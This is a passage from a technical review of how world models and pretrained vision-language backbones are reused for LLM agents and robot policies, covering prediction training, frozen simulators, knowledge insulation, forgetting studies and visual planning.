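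Rewarding both abilities at once can create an awkward incentive. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, train a model to design molecules, and make it predict each molecule's properties before an evaluator measures them. The reward for a step is

r = (1 − α) · (molecule's score) + α · (accuracy of the prediction)

In an invented example with α = 0.5, a molecule that scores 0.8 with a prediction accuracy of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.70, while a worse one that scores 0.7 with an accuracy of 0.9 gets 0.80, so training would favor the worse but more predictable molecule. The method still produced good molecules in practice. Its best ones scored 4.385 on average, compared with 4.214 for the next best method, though the variation between runs was about as large as that gap. An agent trained this way could improve its prediction accuracy just by sticking to familiar actions, and a developer who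 reused the predictor with a policy that tries less familiar ones might find it less accurate than expected.

### Predictions in the agent's own reasoning

*Qwen-AgentWorld* measured how training a model to predict the results of actions affects its own behaviour as an agent. The Qwen team used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model solely to predict what the environment returns after a given action. The training involved no tool calls or multi-step tasks. They then tested the model as an agent without any further training.

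| Test | Before prediction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 64.5% | 67.9% |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 53.6 | 64.9 |

Claw-Eval is the most interesting row, because the prediction training contained no data of that kind.

The team also read the model's reasoning on Terminal-Bench tasks and compared each explicit prediction of the environment's next response with what the terminal returned. Accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. The original model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough. The trained model predicted that the server would reject the address before consulting the route, so it added the address to the table of known recipients, which worked.

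The comparison covers situations that the agent met after training, but that training was for prediction, so the comparison doesn't show what training for action would do. It also covers only the turns where the model stated a prediction, and training may have changed which turns those are. Suppose a model states 100 predictions and gets 70 right. After training, it makes the same 100 predictions, gets the same 70 right, and adds 100 easier ones, of which 87 are right. Its accuracy rises to 78.5%, although it is no better at the original kind of prediction.

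The Qwen team treat the improvement as direct evidence that better foresight made the agent more successful. This is plausible, and the mail-server case fits it. But the team also point out that predicting a terminal's output exercises reasoning and the handling of long inputs. Those skills could help even an agent that never predicts the results of its actions.

Prediction skill seems to carry over between domains fairly well. Running the reinforcement-learning stage on terminal data alone raised the quality score for predicted terminal output from 32.8 to 47.0. It also raised the scores for software engineering from 52.0 to 63.5, for web search from 20.2 to 32.0, and for calls to external tools from 53.5 to 58.5.

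### Training a policy inside a separate world model

The Qwen team also used separate models for the two roles. A larger world model with 397 billion parameters simulated 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, an agent platform absent from its training, and the 35-billion-parameter agent trained in them. The agent's score on Claw-Eval rose from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with 66.7 when a general-purpose language model was the simulator. The agent's starting score was higher than in the earlier test because the team used a different version of the model.

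A policy can also pick up quirks from its simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a search simulator instructed to return tantalizing but incomplete snippets. An agent trained on it went from opening 2.5 full pages per task to 4.0, while an agent trained on a real search engine went from 2.5 to 1.5. The habit was useful in this case, since the simulator-trained agent scored 50.3% on a real search benchmark and the other scored 45.6%. This quirk was deliberate, but a policy would pick up an accidental one in the same way.

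The team tested the simulator's accuracy on recorded interactions from five leading models. These tests measure how well it predicts the results of other agents' actions, so only the new agent's success rate shows how much the simulator helps it. Li and colleagues write that simulators in general are prone to errors when a changing policy reaches unfamiliar states. One system they describe, WebEvolver, alternately retrains the policy and the world model, and it kept improving where agents with a frozen world model had stalled.

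### A frozen world model with a growing record

Researchers can keep a world model current by updating its prompt instead of retraining it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, keeping the world model's weights frozen. They also measured prediction repeatedly as the policy changed, so theirs is the most informative experiment here on the effects of a changing policy.

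The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the way developers train other language models, such as a different optimizer. Testing one proposal by training a model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 GPU-hours. A typical reinforcement-learning run would need 25,600 such tests, or about 1.15 million GPU-hours. To save compute, the researchers instead used GPT-6 Sol to predict how much each proposal would help from the proposal itself and records of past experiments. The policy then trains on the predicted gains.

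The danger follows from a simple identity, with every average taken over the policy's current proposals:

average real gain = average predicted gain + average (real gain − predicted gain)

Training raises the first term on the right but uses no information about the second, so the policy can drift towards proposals that the world model overrates.

Lin and colleagues compared two versions. In one, the world model's 100 records stayed the same throughout training. In the other, the researchers paused training four times to run some of the policy's top-rated proposals for real and add the results to the records. To measure prediction, they ran four of the current policy's proposals in each of a set of research situations held out from training, and checked how often the world model ranked a pair of proposals correctly (guessing would give 50%).

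With fixed records, ranking accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128. By then, the proposal that the world model ranked higher was more likely to be the worse of the two. With refreshed records, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The two policies made different proposals, so the higher accuracy could reflect easier comparisons rather than better predictions. But the researchers also scored one set of proposals, from step 96 of the refreshed version, with both sets of records. Accuracy was 61% with the new records and 46% with the original 100, so the records themselves made a large difference.

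In one example, the frozen world model predicted that a certain optimizer change would help NanoChat, a family of small models, with scores between +0.7 and +1.25, but the actual score was −1.46. When the records stayed fixed, the share of the policy's NanoChat training proposals that used this change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. When the records were refreshed, the bad result was added at the first pause, and the share fell to 8%.

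The choice of experiments mattered as well. The researchers compared three ways to spend the same 200 real runs, and measured the average improvement from the policy's proposals in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| Records given to the world model | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| 100 original records, plus the policy's top-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| 100 original records, plus 100 more random records from the start | 14.76 |
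| 100 original records, plus random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

Fresh data from the current policy alone was not enough. Lin's team suggest that testing the top-rated proposals catches overestimates that random sampling can miss, before training reinforces them.

This kind of world model is frozen in a narrower sense than the image backbones described earlier, because the records are part of GPT-6 Sol's input and its prediction for a given proposal can change whenever someone adds to them. Developers can easily inspect and undo these updates, but testing the world model with one set of records doesn't show how it will perform with another. Retrieving the right records also gets harder as the collection grows. When Ashok and colleagues checked their retrieval system, its top five results contained less than 70% of the transitions it should have found.

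In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the policy's proposals changed during training, but the research situations in the test stayed the same. Over a long project, each proposal would also shape the situations that follow, and prediction errors could build up in ways this test cannot detect.

### Does training for action damage prediction?

A separate frozen world model's predictions can get worse only because its inputs change, and how much worse they get varies a lot. GPT-6 Sol's rankings became misleading, while the frozen terminal predictor described at the start lost only 1.7 percentage points as its policy improved. This is probably because Lin's policy earned its reward from the world model's predictions, so finding the model's mistakes could raise that reward, whereas the terminal agent earned its reward from real tasks.

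If a model uses the same weights to predict and to act, training it to act could also overwrite its ability to predict. This is a real risk for agents that learn to predict first and act afterwards. Li and colleagues describe several such systems, whose designers drop the prediction loss in the second stage because they worry that the two objectives will interfere. The second stage therefore doesn't directly reward accurate prediction.

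The evidence here doesn't establish whether training a model only on rewards for its actions would damage its predictions. A direct test would take a model that predicts well, train it only on those rewards, and measure its predictions again, both on the old states and on the ones it now visits. The shared-weight experiments above don't test this, since PaW keeps a prediction loss throughout, and the Qwen team trained prediction and then stopped. In Dyna-Mind, an agent that simulates outcomes in its reasoning, better simulation went along with greater success, which is mildly encouraging. But its training also supplied the real next states as feedback, so it doesn't show what rewards for actions would do alone.

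Some designers use separate models for the two roles and train both. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, pair a language model that suggests actions in text adventures with a smaller world model that searches ahead in its internal representation. They train the world model for 2,000 steps on the agent's recent experience, then the language model for 200, and repeat. In a detective game, this scored higher than using the language model as a frozen policy or as a frozen encoder of the game's text, though each frozen version was run only once.

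Developers who prefer a single model can guard against worse predictions with little extra work by saving a copy before training for action begins. They can then compare the copy's predictions with the finished agent's on the same new transcripts, and keep the copy as a separate world model if it predicts better.

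## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Many recent robot policies start from a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. Researchers call the resulting policy a vision-language-action model. Developers hope the robot will inherit some of the network's general knowledge and, for example, pick up an object that appears in no robot dataset. Freezing the pretrained network has often produced robots that can barely act, while training all of it can ruin abilities the developer wanted to keep. One promising compromise is to train the pretrained network but block part of the training signal from reaching it. Estimates of how much these models forget range from almost everything to almost nothing, largely because researchers train them differently and test different abilities.

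### The backbone and the action module

The main study of this compromise is *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It starts from the company's earlier model, π0, whose backbone is PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters in its language part. The backbone receives camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position. A new action module with 300 million parameters, called an action expert, reads the backbone's features and outputs the next 50 commands for the robot.

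Generating the commands as tokens with the language model itself is slow. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that works this way, takes about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement. The small action module in π0 generates all 50 commands together, so π0 can update its plan about ten times a second, compared with 1.3 times for models that generate actions as tokens.

The module uses a method called flow matching. During training, the developer mixes the correct commands a with random noise ω:

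x = τ·a + (1 − τ)·ω

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, and the module learns to predict ω − a from x. Suppose the correct command is 4, the noise is −2 and τ is 0.5. Then x is 1 and the correct prediction is −6. Subtracting half of that from x gives 4, the correct command. When the robot is running, the module starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps, predicting again at each step.

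### Three ways to train the model

The simplest option is to freeze the PaliGemma backbone and train only the action module. This keeps everything PaliGemma learned, but PaliGemma was not trained on robot data, so its features may lack information needed to control a robot.

Another option is to train all the weights, as the original π0 recipe does. But the action module starts with random weights, and its early errors can distort useful features in the backbone. A randomly initialised head can do the same in a fully fine-tuned image classifier.

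Driess and colleagues propose a third option, which they call knowledge insulation. A stop-gradient keeps the action module's errors from reaching the backbone, so the flow-matching loss changes only the module. The backbone still trains, but on other tasks. It learns to predict the robot's actions as tokens, and it also trains on ordinary image captions, visual questions and object locations. To turn movements into tokens, the team use a method called FAST, which compresses each movement over time, rounds the result and merges common combinations. The total loss is

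L = token loss + α · flow-matching loss

With the stop-gradient in place, the two losses act on separate sets of weights, so the team can set α to 1 without having to balance the losses against each other. The robot needs the action tokens only during training and uses the faster module when it runs.

### The stop-gradient in the attention layers

The backbone and the action module interact only in the attention layers, where each token collects information from other tokens. Every token has a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much weight the other token gets, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Write b for tokens that the backbone processes and a for tokens that the action module processes. The outputs are

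E_b = P_bb · V_b

E_a = P_ab · sg(V_b) + P_aa · V_a

where V contains the values and P the attention weights. The action module's weights come from

[P_ab, P_aa] = softmax([Q_a · sg(K_b)ᵀ, Q_a · K_aᵀ])

where Q contains the queries and K the keys. Softmax turns the matches into positive weights that add up to 1. The operation sg leaves a number as it is when the network computes its output, but treats it as a constant when training computes the slopes.

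Both the keys and the values need a stop-gradient. If the developer blocked gradients only through the values, the action loss could still change the backbone through the keys, because the keys affect which tokens the module attends to. The queries Q_a stay trainable, so the module can learn which of the backbone's features to attend to.

The backbone's tokens never attend to the action module, so the equation for E_b contains nothing from it. The team also prevent the module from attending to the action tokens, because those tokens reveal the correct movement during training. HybridVLA, a similar design by another group, lets the tokens attend to the continuous actions, and it did much worse in one of the team's tests.

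Driess and colleagues write that blocking the gradient is sensible "if and only if" the backbone also trains to predict actions. Without that second task, a stop-gradient leaves the backbone with no training signal for robot control. If its features record that there is a spoon on the table but give its position only roughly, the module can't work out a precise grasp from them, however long it trains. Training on captions and visual questions would still update the backbone's weights, but these tasks rarely require a position to the nearest centimetre. Predicting action tokens does, so training on that task adds the information to the features.

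All the weights in an insulated backbone can therefore still change, unlike those in a frozen one, so earlier test results for PaliGemma may no longer apply.

### What the robots could do

The team tested most tasks on real robots, giving each policy ten attempts per task. In one task, a robot arm in an unfamiliar kitchen had to open a drawer, put three items in it and close it. In another, a robot had to clear 12 objects from a table, following instructions about which to pick up. In a third, a robot had to fold shirts.

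Driess and colleagues report that robot policies with a frozen vision-language backbone scored 0% in drawer and shirt-folding tests, and conclude that the pretrained features are not enough for robot control.

When gradients flowed freely from the action module, the robots were worse at following instructions. In one example, π0 was told to put a spoon in the bin but picked up a piece of trash. In the drawer task, a model with the same two action losses but no stop-gradient also had trouble following instructions. However, such a model followed instructions well in the table task when its training included general image-text data. The stop-gradient is thus one way to protect instruction following, and general image-text data may be another. Such data was especially important when the robot had to move objects absent from its training.

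π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance on the table task. This gain probably comes from the action tokens and not from the stop-gradient, since π0-FAST, which has no separate action module, learned just as quickly. Training with both kinds of action output costs about 20% more computation. If that applies to every step, the insulated model reached π0's level with roughly a sixth of the computation (1.2/7.5 = 0.16).

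Results on public benchmarks are closer. DROID is a set of tabletop tasks for real robots, scored here by how much of each task the robot completes. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is a competing model that predicts a series of actions in parallel.

| Test | Insulated model | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, average score | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | not reported |
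| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.0% | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 97.8% | 98.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 95.6% | 95.8% | 88.6% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-10 | 85.8% | 85.2% | 60.2% | 94.5% |

Each DROID score has a margin of 0.09 either way, so the ranges overlap and the order could be due to chance. On LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks, the insulated model is almost 9 points behind OpenVLA-OFT.

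LIBERO also gives some evidence about reuse in a new domain. The team first trained the insulated model on data from many robots, but not on LIBERO, and then fine-tuned it on LIBERO. On LIBERO-90, a larger set of tasks, it scored 96.0%, compared with 92.7% for the same design without the earlier robot training. The earlier training added about 1 point on each of the four sets in the table.

Driess and colleagues infer from the robots' behaviour that the backbone kept its knowledge. They do not report how well it still answers ordinary questions about pictures, which other researchers measured later.

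### Freezing or restraining particular parts

Although a fully frozen backbone fails, some parts of it may not need to change. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of the vision-language model and trained the rest. Their backbones contain two image encoders: DINOv2, which is good at geometry, and SigLIP, which links images to text. They tested one small robot model in the SimplerEnv simulator and a different one in LIBERO. The table shows success rates.

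| Frozen part | SimplerEnv, familiar tasks | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar tasks | LIBERO-90, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% |
| DINOv2 | 30.5% | 33.6% | 89% |
| SigLIP | 31.0% | 29.7% | 73% |
| Both image encoders | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92% |
| Early language layers | 0.0% | 2.2% | 91% |
| All language layers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Whole vision-language model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19% |

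The language layers clearly need to adapt, and freezing DINOv2 helps in every column. The other results are less consistent. Freezing the early language layers severely hurt performance in SimplerEnv but helped in LIBERO. The two tests used different robot models, so either the model or the tasks could explain the difference. Freezing both encoders in SimplerEnv also did worse than freezing either one alone, which is odd and suggests that some of these differences may be noise.

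Huang and colleagues suggest restraining the weights instead of freezing them. Their method, MAPS, allows an ordinary training step and then, at steps chosen by a test on the gradient, pulls the weights part of the way back towards their pretrained values θ₀:

θ ← θ̃ − λₖ · r · (θ̃ − θ₀)

Here θ̃ is the result of the ordinary step, and r is the share of the current distance from θ₀ that this step added. Suppose a layer's distance from its pretrained weights grows from 1 to 1.25. Then r is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. With λₖ = 1, the pull brings the distance back to 1. With λₖ = 0.5 it ends at 1.125, and with λₖ = 0 it stays at 1.25. MAPS sets λₖ separately for each layer k out of n:

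λₖ = λₘₐₓ · (1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1))

The pull toward pretrained values is strongest in the first layers of DINOv2 and falls steadily to zero at the end of the language layers. New parts, such as the action module, have no pretrained values, so they train without this pull.

On a real robot arm, MAPS raised success from 40.0% to 72.5% on familiar tasks and from 22.5% to 52.5% on altered versions, with ten trials per task. The benefit varies by model. On unfamiliar SimplerEnv tasks, MAPS raised one model's success from 8.9% to 35.8% but another's only from 32.9% to 34.4%. The 35.8% result is only about 2 points higher than the result from simply freezing DINOv2, so a developer who already knows which part to freeze may not need the more complicated method.

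### A visual test score that fell to almost zero

A model can perform well on robot tasks despite a severe loss of other abilities. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on robot data and then tested them on ordinary visual questions. One test, POPE, measures whether a model can tell if particular objects appear in a picture. Training on robot data alone reduced the POPE score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 88.87% to 0.04%. Scores still fell steeply when the team mixed robot data and general visual questions in equal parts.

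POPE's questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 0.04% suggests that the model no longer gives usable answers, perhaps because it has learned to produce something else when it receives an image and an instruction. The model is then useless for answering questions, but it probably hasn't lost all ability to recognise objects, and the score doesn't show how much visual knowledge remains in its features. A learned change in output is a less convincing explanation for the mixed training, where the visual questions should have preserved the model's ability to answer.

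*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, OpenVLA scored 0 in English and 43.0 in Chinese, while the model it was built from scored 66.2 and 55.7. A loss of visual knowledge alone would not explain why the score fell to 0 only in English.

Yu's team deal with the loss by keeping two copies of the vision-language model. One stays frozen and the other trains on robot data. At every layer, the trainable copy attends to its own keys and values and to those of the frozen copy:

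K = [sg(K_frozen), K_trainable]

V = [sg(V_frozen), V_trainable]

The action module then reads the trainable copy's features. The stop-gradient has less effect here than in the Physical Intelligence design because the frozen copy's weights cannot change. Blocking the gradient mainly saves computation.

In SimplerEnv, the pair of 4-billion-parameter copies, one frozen and one trained, succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 55.2% for a single trained copy and 56.3% for a single 8-billion-parameter model. Training both copies gave 58.8%, so most of the improvement seems to depend on keeping one frozen. On a real robot arm, the pair picked up a block of an unfamiliar colour in 15 of 30 trials, and the single copy did so in 9 of 30.

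These results also help explain why freezing the only backbone fails. Frozen features can be useful to a robot as long as another part of the network is free to learn what they lack. The frozen copy also answers ordinary questions exactly as before when run by itself. This approach requires running two large networks, although Yu and colleagues recovered part of the gain by training a single network, which reached 58.4%, to imitate the pair's features.

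### Adapters and actions written in words

Low-rank adapters can keep the backbone's abilities with less compute. Hancock and colleagues froze the weights of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter vision-language model, and trained only adapters on robot data. They also rewrote the robot's movements as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, so that the new data would resemble Gemma's earlier training data. The resulting model, VLM2VLA, first writes a list of subtasks, then a rough movement plan for each, and finally the distances.

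VLM2VLA kept more than 85% of Gemma's performance on visual question-answering tests. On TextVQA, which asks about text in images, its score fell from 68.9 to 64.9. The adapters seem to account for most of this retention, because a version that replaced the digits in the movements with ten rarely used tokens still scored 64.2. But the comparison does not include a fully fine-tuned Gemma, which would show more directly how much the adapters helped.

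Writing actions in words affected what the robot could do more than how well it answered visual questions. When the task was to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 30% for the version that represented actions with rare tokens. Both versions had kept most of their ability to answer visual questions, so a robot can retain knowledge and still fail to use it when choosing an action.

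VLM2VLA shows that a robot model can keep most of its backbone's abilities, but the method has serious practical limits. One round of action generation typically takes 6.1 seconds, which is much too slow for a task like folding a shirt. The robot can move its gripper but not rotate it, and a separate model has to check whether each subtask is finished. OpenVLA, which was trained on much more robot data, did better on simple, familiar tasks.

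### Forgetting earlier robot tasks

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict the results for POPE. It tests whether a robot still performs its earlier tasks after learning new ones. The researchers trained each model on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence. They stored some examples from each earlier task and replayed them during later training, drawing half of the training data from the stored examples and half from the new task. They measured forgetting of task k as

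average over later stages t of (success on k just after learning it − success on k after stage t)

The table shows this loss in percentage points, averaged over three sets of tasks. The small model is a transformer with about 15 million parameters, trained almost entirely from scratch.

| Stored examples per earlier task | π0 | GR00T N1.5 | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about 20% of the data) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 26.2 |
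| 100 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 46.3 |
| 10 | 58.3 | 74.7 | 71.0 |

The large models resist forgetting only when they are also trained on stored examples from the old tasks. With no stored examples, π0 lost 69.6 points on LIBERO-Object and GR00T lost 75.2. Pretraining isn't the only reason the large models forget less than the small one. With 1,000 stored examples, a version of π0 trained from scratch also forgot nothing, though it learned the tasks less well to begin with, averaging 65.5% success compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version.

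GR00T is a useful case because the researchers froze its vision and language backbone and trained only its action module, so it lost those 75 points without any change to the backbone. Freezing protected the backbone's features, but the robot's skill at each task also depended on the action module, which kept changing.

GR00T also shows that a frozen backbone can work in a robot. Just after learning each LIBERO-Object task, it succeeded more than 96% of the time. The main difference from Physical Intelligence's 0% result may be that GR00T's action module had already trained on robot data, whereas the new module for PaliGemma started from random weights. LIBERO's simulated tasks may also be easier than opening a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 0% result applies to a particular backbone and set of tasks, not to all frozen backbones.

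### Swapping backbones and action modules

To find out which part of π0 was forgetting, the researchers saved the model after one task and again after the next. They paired each version's backbone with the other version's action module and tested both combinations on the earlier task. They stored only ten examples per task so that there would be plenty of forgetting to study.

Both combinations did worse than the model saved just after the earlier task, but better than the fully updated one. In all four sets of tasks, the new backbone hurt performance more than the new action module did. The researchers conclude that the backbone is the main source of forgetting.

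The swap can't fully distinguish lost knowledge from a mismatch between the backbone and the module. Suppose the correct output is 6, and the old model gets it from a backbone feature of 2 and a module that multiplies by 3. After more training, the feature is 3 and the module multiplies by 2. The updated model still gives 6 and has forgotten nothing, but the new backbone with the old module gives 9, and the old backbone with the new module gives 4. Some of the harm done by the new backbone may come from this kind of mismatch, as the researchers also mention. In π0 the updated model did get worse, so mismatch can't explain all of the loss, but the experiment doesn't measure how much it explains.

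The researchers also tested whether the backbone retained knowledge of the earlier task. They took the backbone saved after training on the later task, retrained the model on the earlier one, and counted the steps it needed to regain its best success rate. The figures are percentages of the steps needed the first time.

| Set of tasks | π0 | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
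| LIBERO-Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

This is good evidence that π0 had kept most of what it needed for the old task. But by the time of the retraining, π0 had trained on more LIBERO tasks than when it first learned the old one, so it might have learned any similar task faster. The evidence would be stronger if π0 had also been trained on a completely new task at that point, to show how much of the speed came from retaining the old one.

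### Why the findings disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues tested whether a model could still answer questions about pictures, while the continual-learning study tested whether it could still do earlier robot tasks. Both groups found severe forgetting when they trained the models only on new robot data.

Much of the remaining difference comes from what the replayed data contained. Both groups tried drawing half of the training data from old material and got very different results, so the proportion can't be the main factor. The stored robot examples came from the same tasks the researchers later tested. Even then, ten examples per task were far too few, though they still made up half of the training data. General visual questions have to represent everything the backbone learned from the web, which is much harder to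 cover. Results for other models that trained on general data are also mixed. In tests by Hancock and colleagues, MolmoAct scored 57.5 on TextVQA, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 scored only 10.0.

The methods also train different amounts of the backbone. Yu's team trained all of it before testing it on POPE. In the continual-learning experiments, GR00T's backbone was frozen, while π0 had adapters in its language part and a fully trained image encoder. VLM2VLA used adapters throughout and kept most of its question-answering ability without training on any general data. That result fits the usual finding that training with adapters causes less forgetting, but none of these experiments varied the number of trainable weights while keeping the model, data and tests the same.

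These differences don't establish whether knowledge that seems lost is still in the model. Yu and colleagues did not retrain their model on visual questions to see how quickly its POPE score recovered. The score might recover within a few steps, as π0's old skills did, particularly if the model had mostly stopped answering in the right form. If the robot training damaged the visual features themselves, relearning would take much longer. A short retraining run, compared with the same run on a network that had never learned to answer such questions, would help distinguish these two cases.

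If a robot policy can relearn old tasks quickly, developers would need less retraining to repair it, and its backbone would be a good starting point for another domain. But a robot that fails an old task will keep failing it until someone retrains it, even if 7% of the original training would be enough.

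## Visual world models reused for planning and control

A robot can also choose its movements using a model that predicts what its cameras will see. Some researchers freeze an image or video encoder, train a predictor of its future features, and search for actions whose predicted result resembles the goal. Others fine-tune a video generator to produce the robot's actions together with future frames. The frozen encoders have been fairly easy to reuse, with some loss of speed and performance. Predictors trained alongside one policy are much harder to reuse, and in the video game Pong they worked poorly for training a new policy.

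### Searching for actions in a frozen feature space

Researchers at Meta took the search approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They pretrained an encoder on internet video, froze it, and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on its features. The predictor learned from only 62 hours of robot-arm recordings in the public Droid dataset, with no task labels or rewards. It estimates the next features from the current ones and a movement of the arm.

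To choose movements, the planner compares predicted features with those of a photograph of the goal. Write E for the frozen encoder and P for the predictor:

ẑ₀ = E(current image)

ẑₖ = P(ẑₖ₋₁, aₖ)

chosen actions = the sequence a₁, …, a_H that minimises ‖ẑ_H − E(goal image)‖

H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and the last line measures the distance between two sets of features. This design has no policy network to train, so a new task needs only a new goal photograph.

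The planner draws 800 random action sequences, uses the predictor to estimate where each would end, and keeps the ones that end closest to the goal. It then draws a new batch around them and repeats this ten times. The arm makes only the first movement of the resulting plan before the system takes a new picture and plans again, so each new plan starts from the observed result of the last movement.

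A planner that picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome tends to pick one whose prediction is too optimistic. Suppose all 800 sequences in a batch would end equally far from the goal, and the predictor's errors in that distance are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The prediction for the chosen sequence will then be about 3.2 units too close to the goal. Meta's planner capped each movement at about 13 centimetres, which probably helped keep the search near movements in the predictor's training data.

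The Meta team tested *V-JEPA 2* on Franka robot arms in two labs, without collecting any training data from those robots. Each lab ran ten trials per task.

| Task | Lab 1 | Lab 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% |
| Move a cup already in the gripper | 90% | 60% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% |

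This is good evidence that the encoder and predictor work in new places, but grasping was unreliable, especially with the box. Oddly, the robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the longer task includes a grasp. This could be due to chance, with only ten trials per lab, and the intermediate goal images the planner received for picking and placing may also have helped. Users have to supply those images. Planning is also slow, at about 16 seconds per movement, although planning with a full video generator took about 4 minutes.

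The Meta team points out that the predictor depends on what the frozen features contain. If those features barely distinguish a gripper holding a box from one resting against it, a failed grasp will look almost as close to the goal as a successful one, and more searching won't fix that. The features are also useful well beyond robotics. Combined with a language model, the V-JEPA 2 encoder scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos.

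### Freezing the predictor as well

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor learned from robot recordings from the start. A predictor could instead learn from ordinary video and receive actions later, which raises the question of whether to freeze it too. Baldassarre, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Features*, tested this. They froze the image encoder DINOv2 and trained a predictor of its features on about 66 million web videos. To add actions, they inserted a small network, called an action block, after each block of the predictor:

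q ← q + MLP([q, a])

Here q is the predictor's working estimate for one patch of the next frame, a is the action, and MLP is the new network. Each action block initially adds nothing, so the predictor starts out behaving as it did before.

They compared three ways of training the predictor, all with the encoder frozen. The tasks were simple simulations of pushing a T-shaped block into place, getting past a wall, and steering through a maze. The table shows how often a planner using each predictor succeeded in 512 attempts.

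| What trains | PushT | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole predictor, from random weights | 46.9% | 87.1% | 59.4% |
| Action blocks only | 49.4% | 91.1% | 61.6% |
| Whole predictor, from pretrained weights | 59.4% | 93.8% | 68.7% |

Freezing the pretrained predictor lowered performance by 10.0 points on PushT, 2.7 on Wall and 7.1 on PointMaze. The frozen predictor beat one trained from scratch by only 2 to 4 points, which may be due to chance, since each difference has a standard error of 2 to 3 points with 512 attempts. Baldassarre and colleagues expect a larger benefit in settings that look more like their web videos, which is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

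This drawback may arise because the action blocks, like low-rank adapters, change the inputs to the later frozen layers. Like adapters, they also let one copy of the original predictor serve many tasks.

Freezing the encoder also keeps predicted features in the same form as real ones. Baldassarre and colleagues trained a linear head to label the objects in current frames, then applied it unchanged to features predicted for future frames. On a set of varied videos, the head scored 52.8 on real features, 51.6 on features predicted 0.2 seconds ahead, and 47.0 on those predicted 0.5 seconds ahead. Using the last observed frame as the prediction scored 47.9 and 42.1 at the same two intervals. The predictions became inaccurate as the interval approached one second, so a developer can reuse the head this way only over short intervals.

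Performance depends heavily on the choice of encoder. Replacing DINOv2 with the image compressor from Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator, lowered the score for labelling street scenes half a second ahead from 53.2 to 13.0. The compressor's features are good for reconstructing an image, which is a different task from recognising its contents.

Developers can also freeze only part of the encoder. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) pretrained an encoder on photographs, froze its first three layers, and trained the last one together with the world model of DreamerV3, an agent that learns by practising in its own predictions. On three simulated control tasks, the partly frozen version averaged 837 after 100,000 steps, compared with 459 for ordinary DreamerV3. On 16 tasks, it averaged 828 after a million steps,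 compared with 803, and did clearly worse on a few of them. Frozen features seem to help most when the agent has little experience.

### Video generators that also produce actions

A video generator trained on web videos can already continue a scene plausibly, for example by showing a hand opening a drawer. Two systems from 2026, Cosmos Policy and DreamZero, turn such generators into robot policies. Researchers call them world-action models. Given the history h, such a model can choose an action a and then predict the next observation o, like the agents described earlier. It can also work in the reverse order:

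p(a, o | h) = p(o | h) · p(a | h, o)

It then imagines the next frames first and works out which action would produce them.

*Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (Dao, Yamsani et al., 2026) describes DreamZero as first predicting future frames, then using them as context for its actions. Cosmos Policy makes only minor changes to the video generator's architecture. It puts the robot's state and an estimate of how well the task is going into the same internal representation as the video. According to *WAM-RL* (Qian, Chi et al., 2026), a single further stage of training teaches the model to generate actions, future images and these estimates together. It can then plan by comparing the estimates for different futures.

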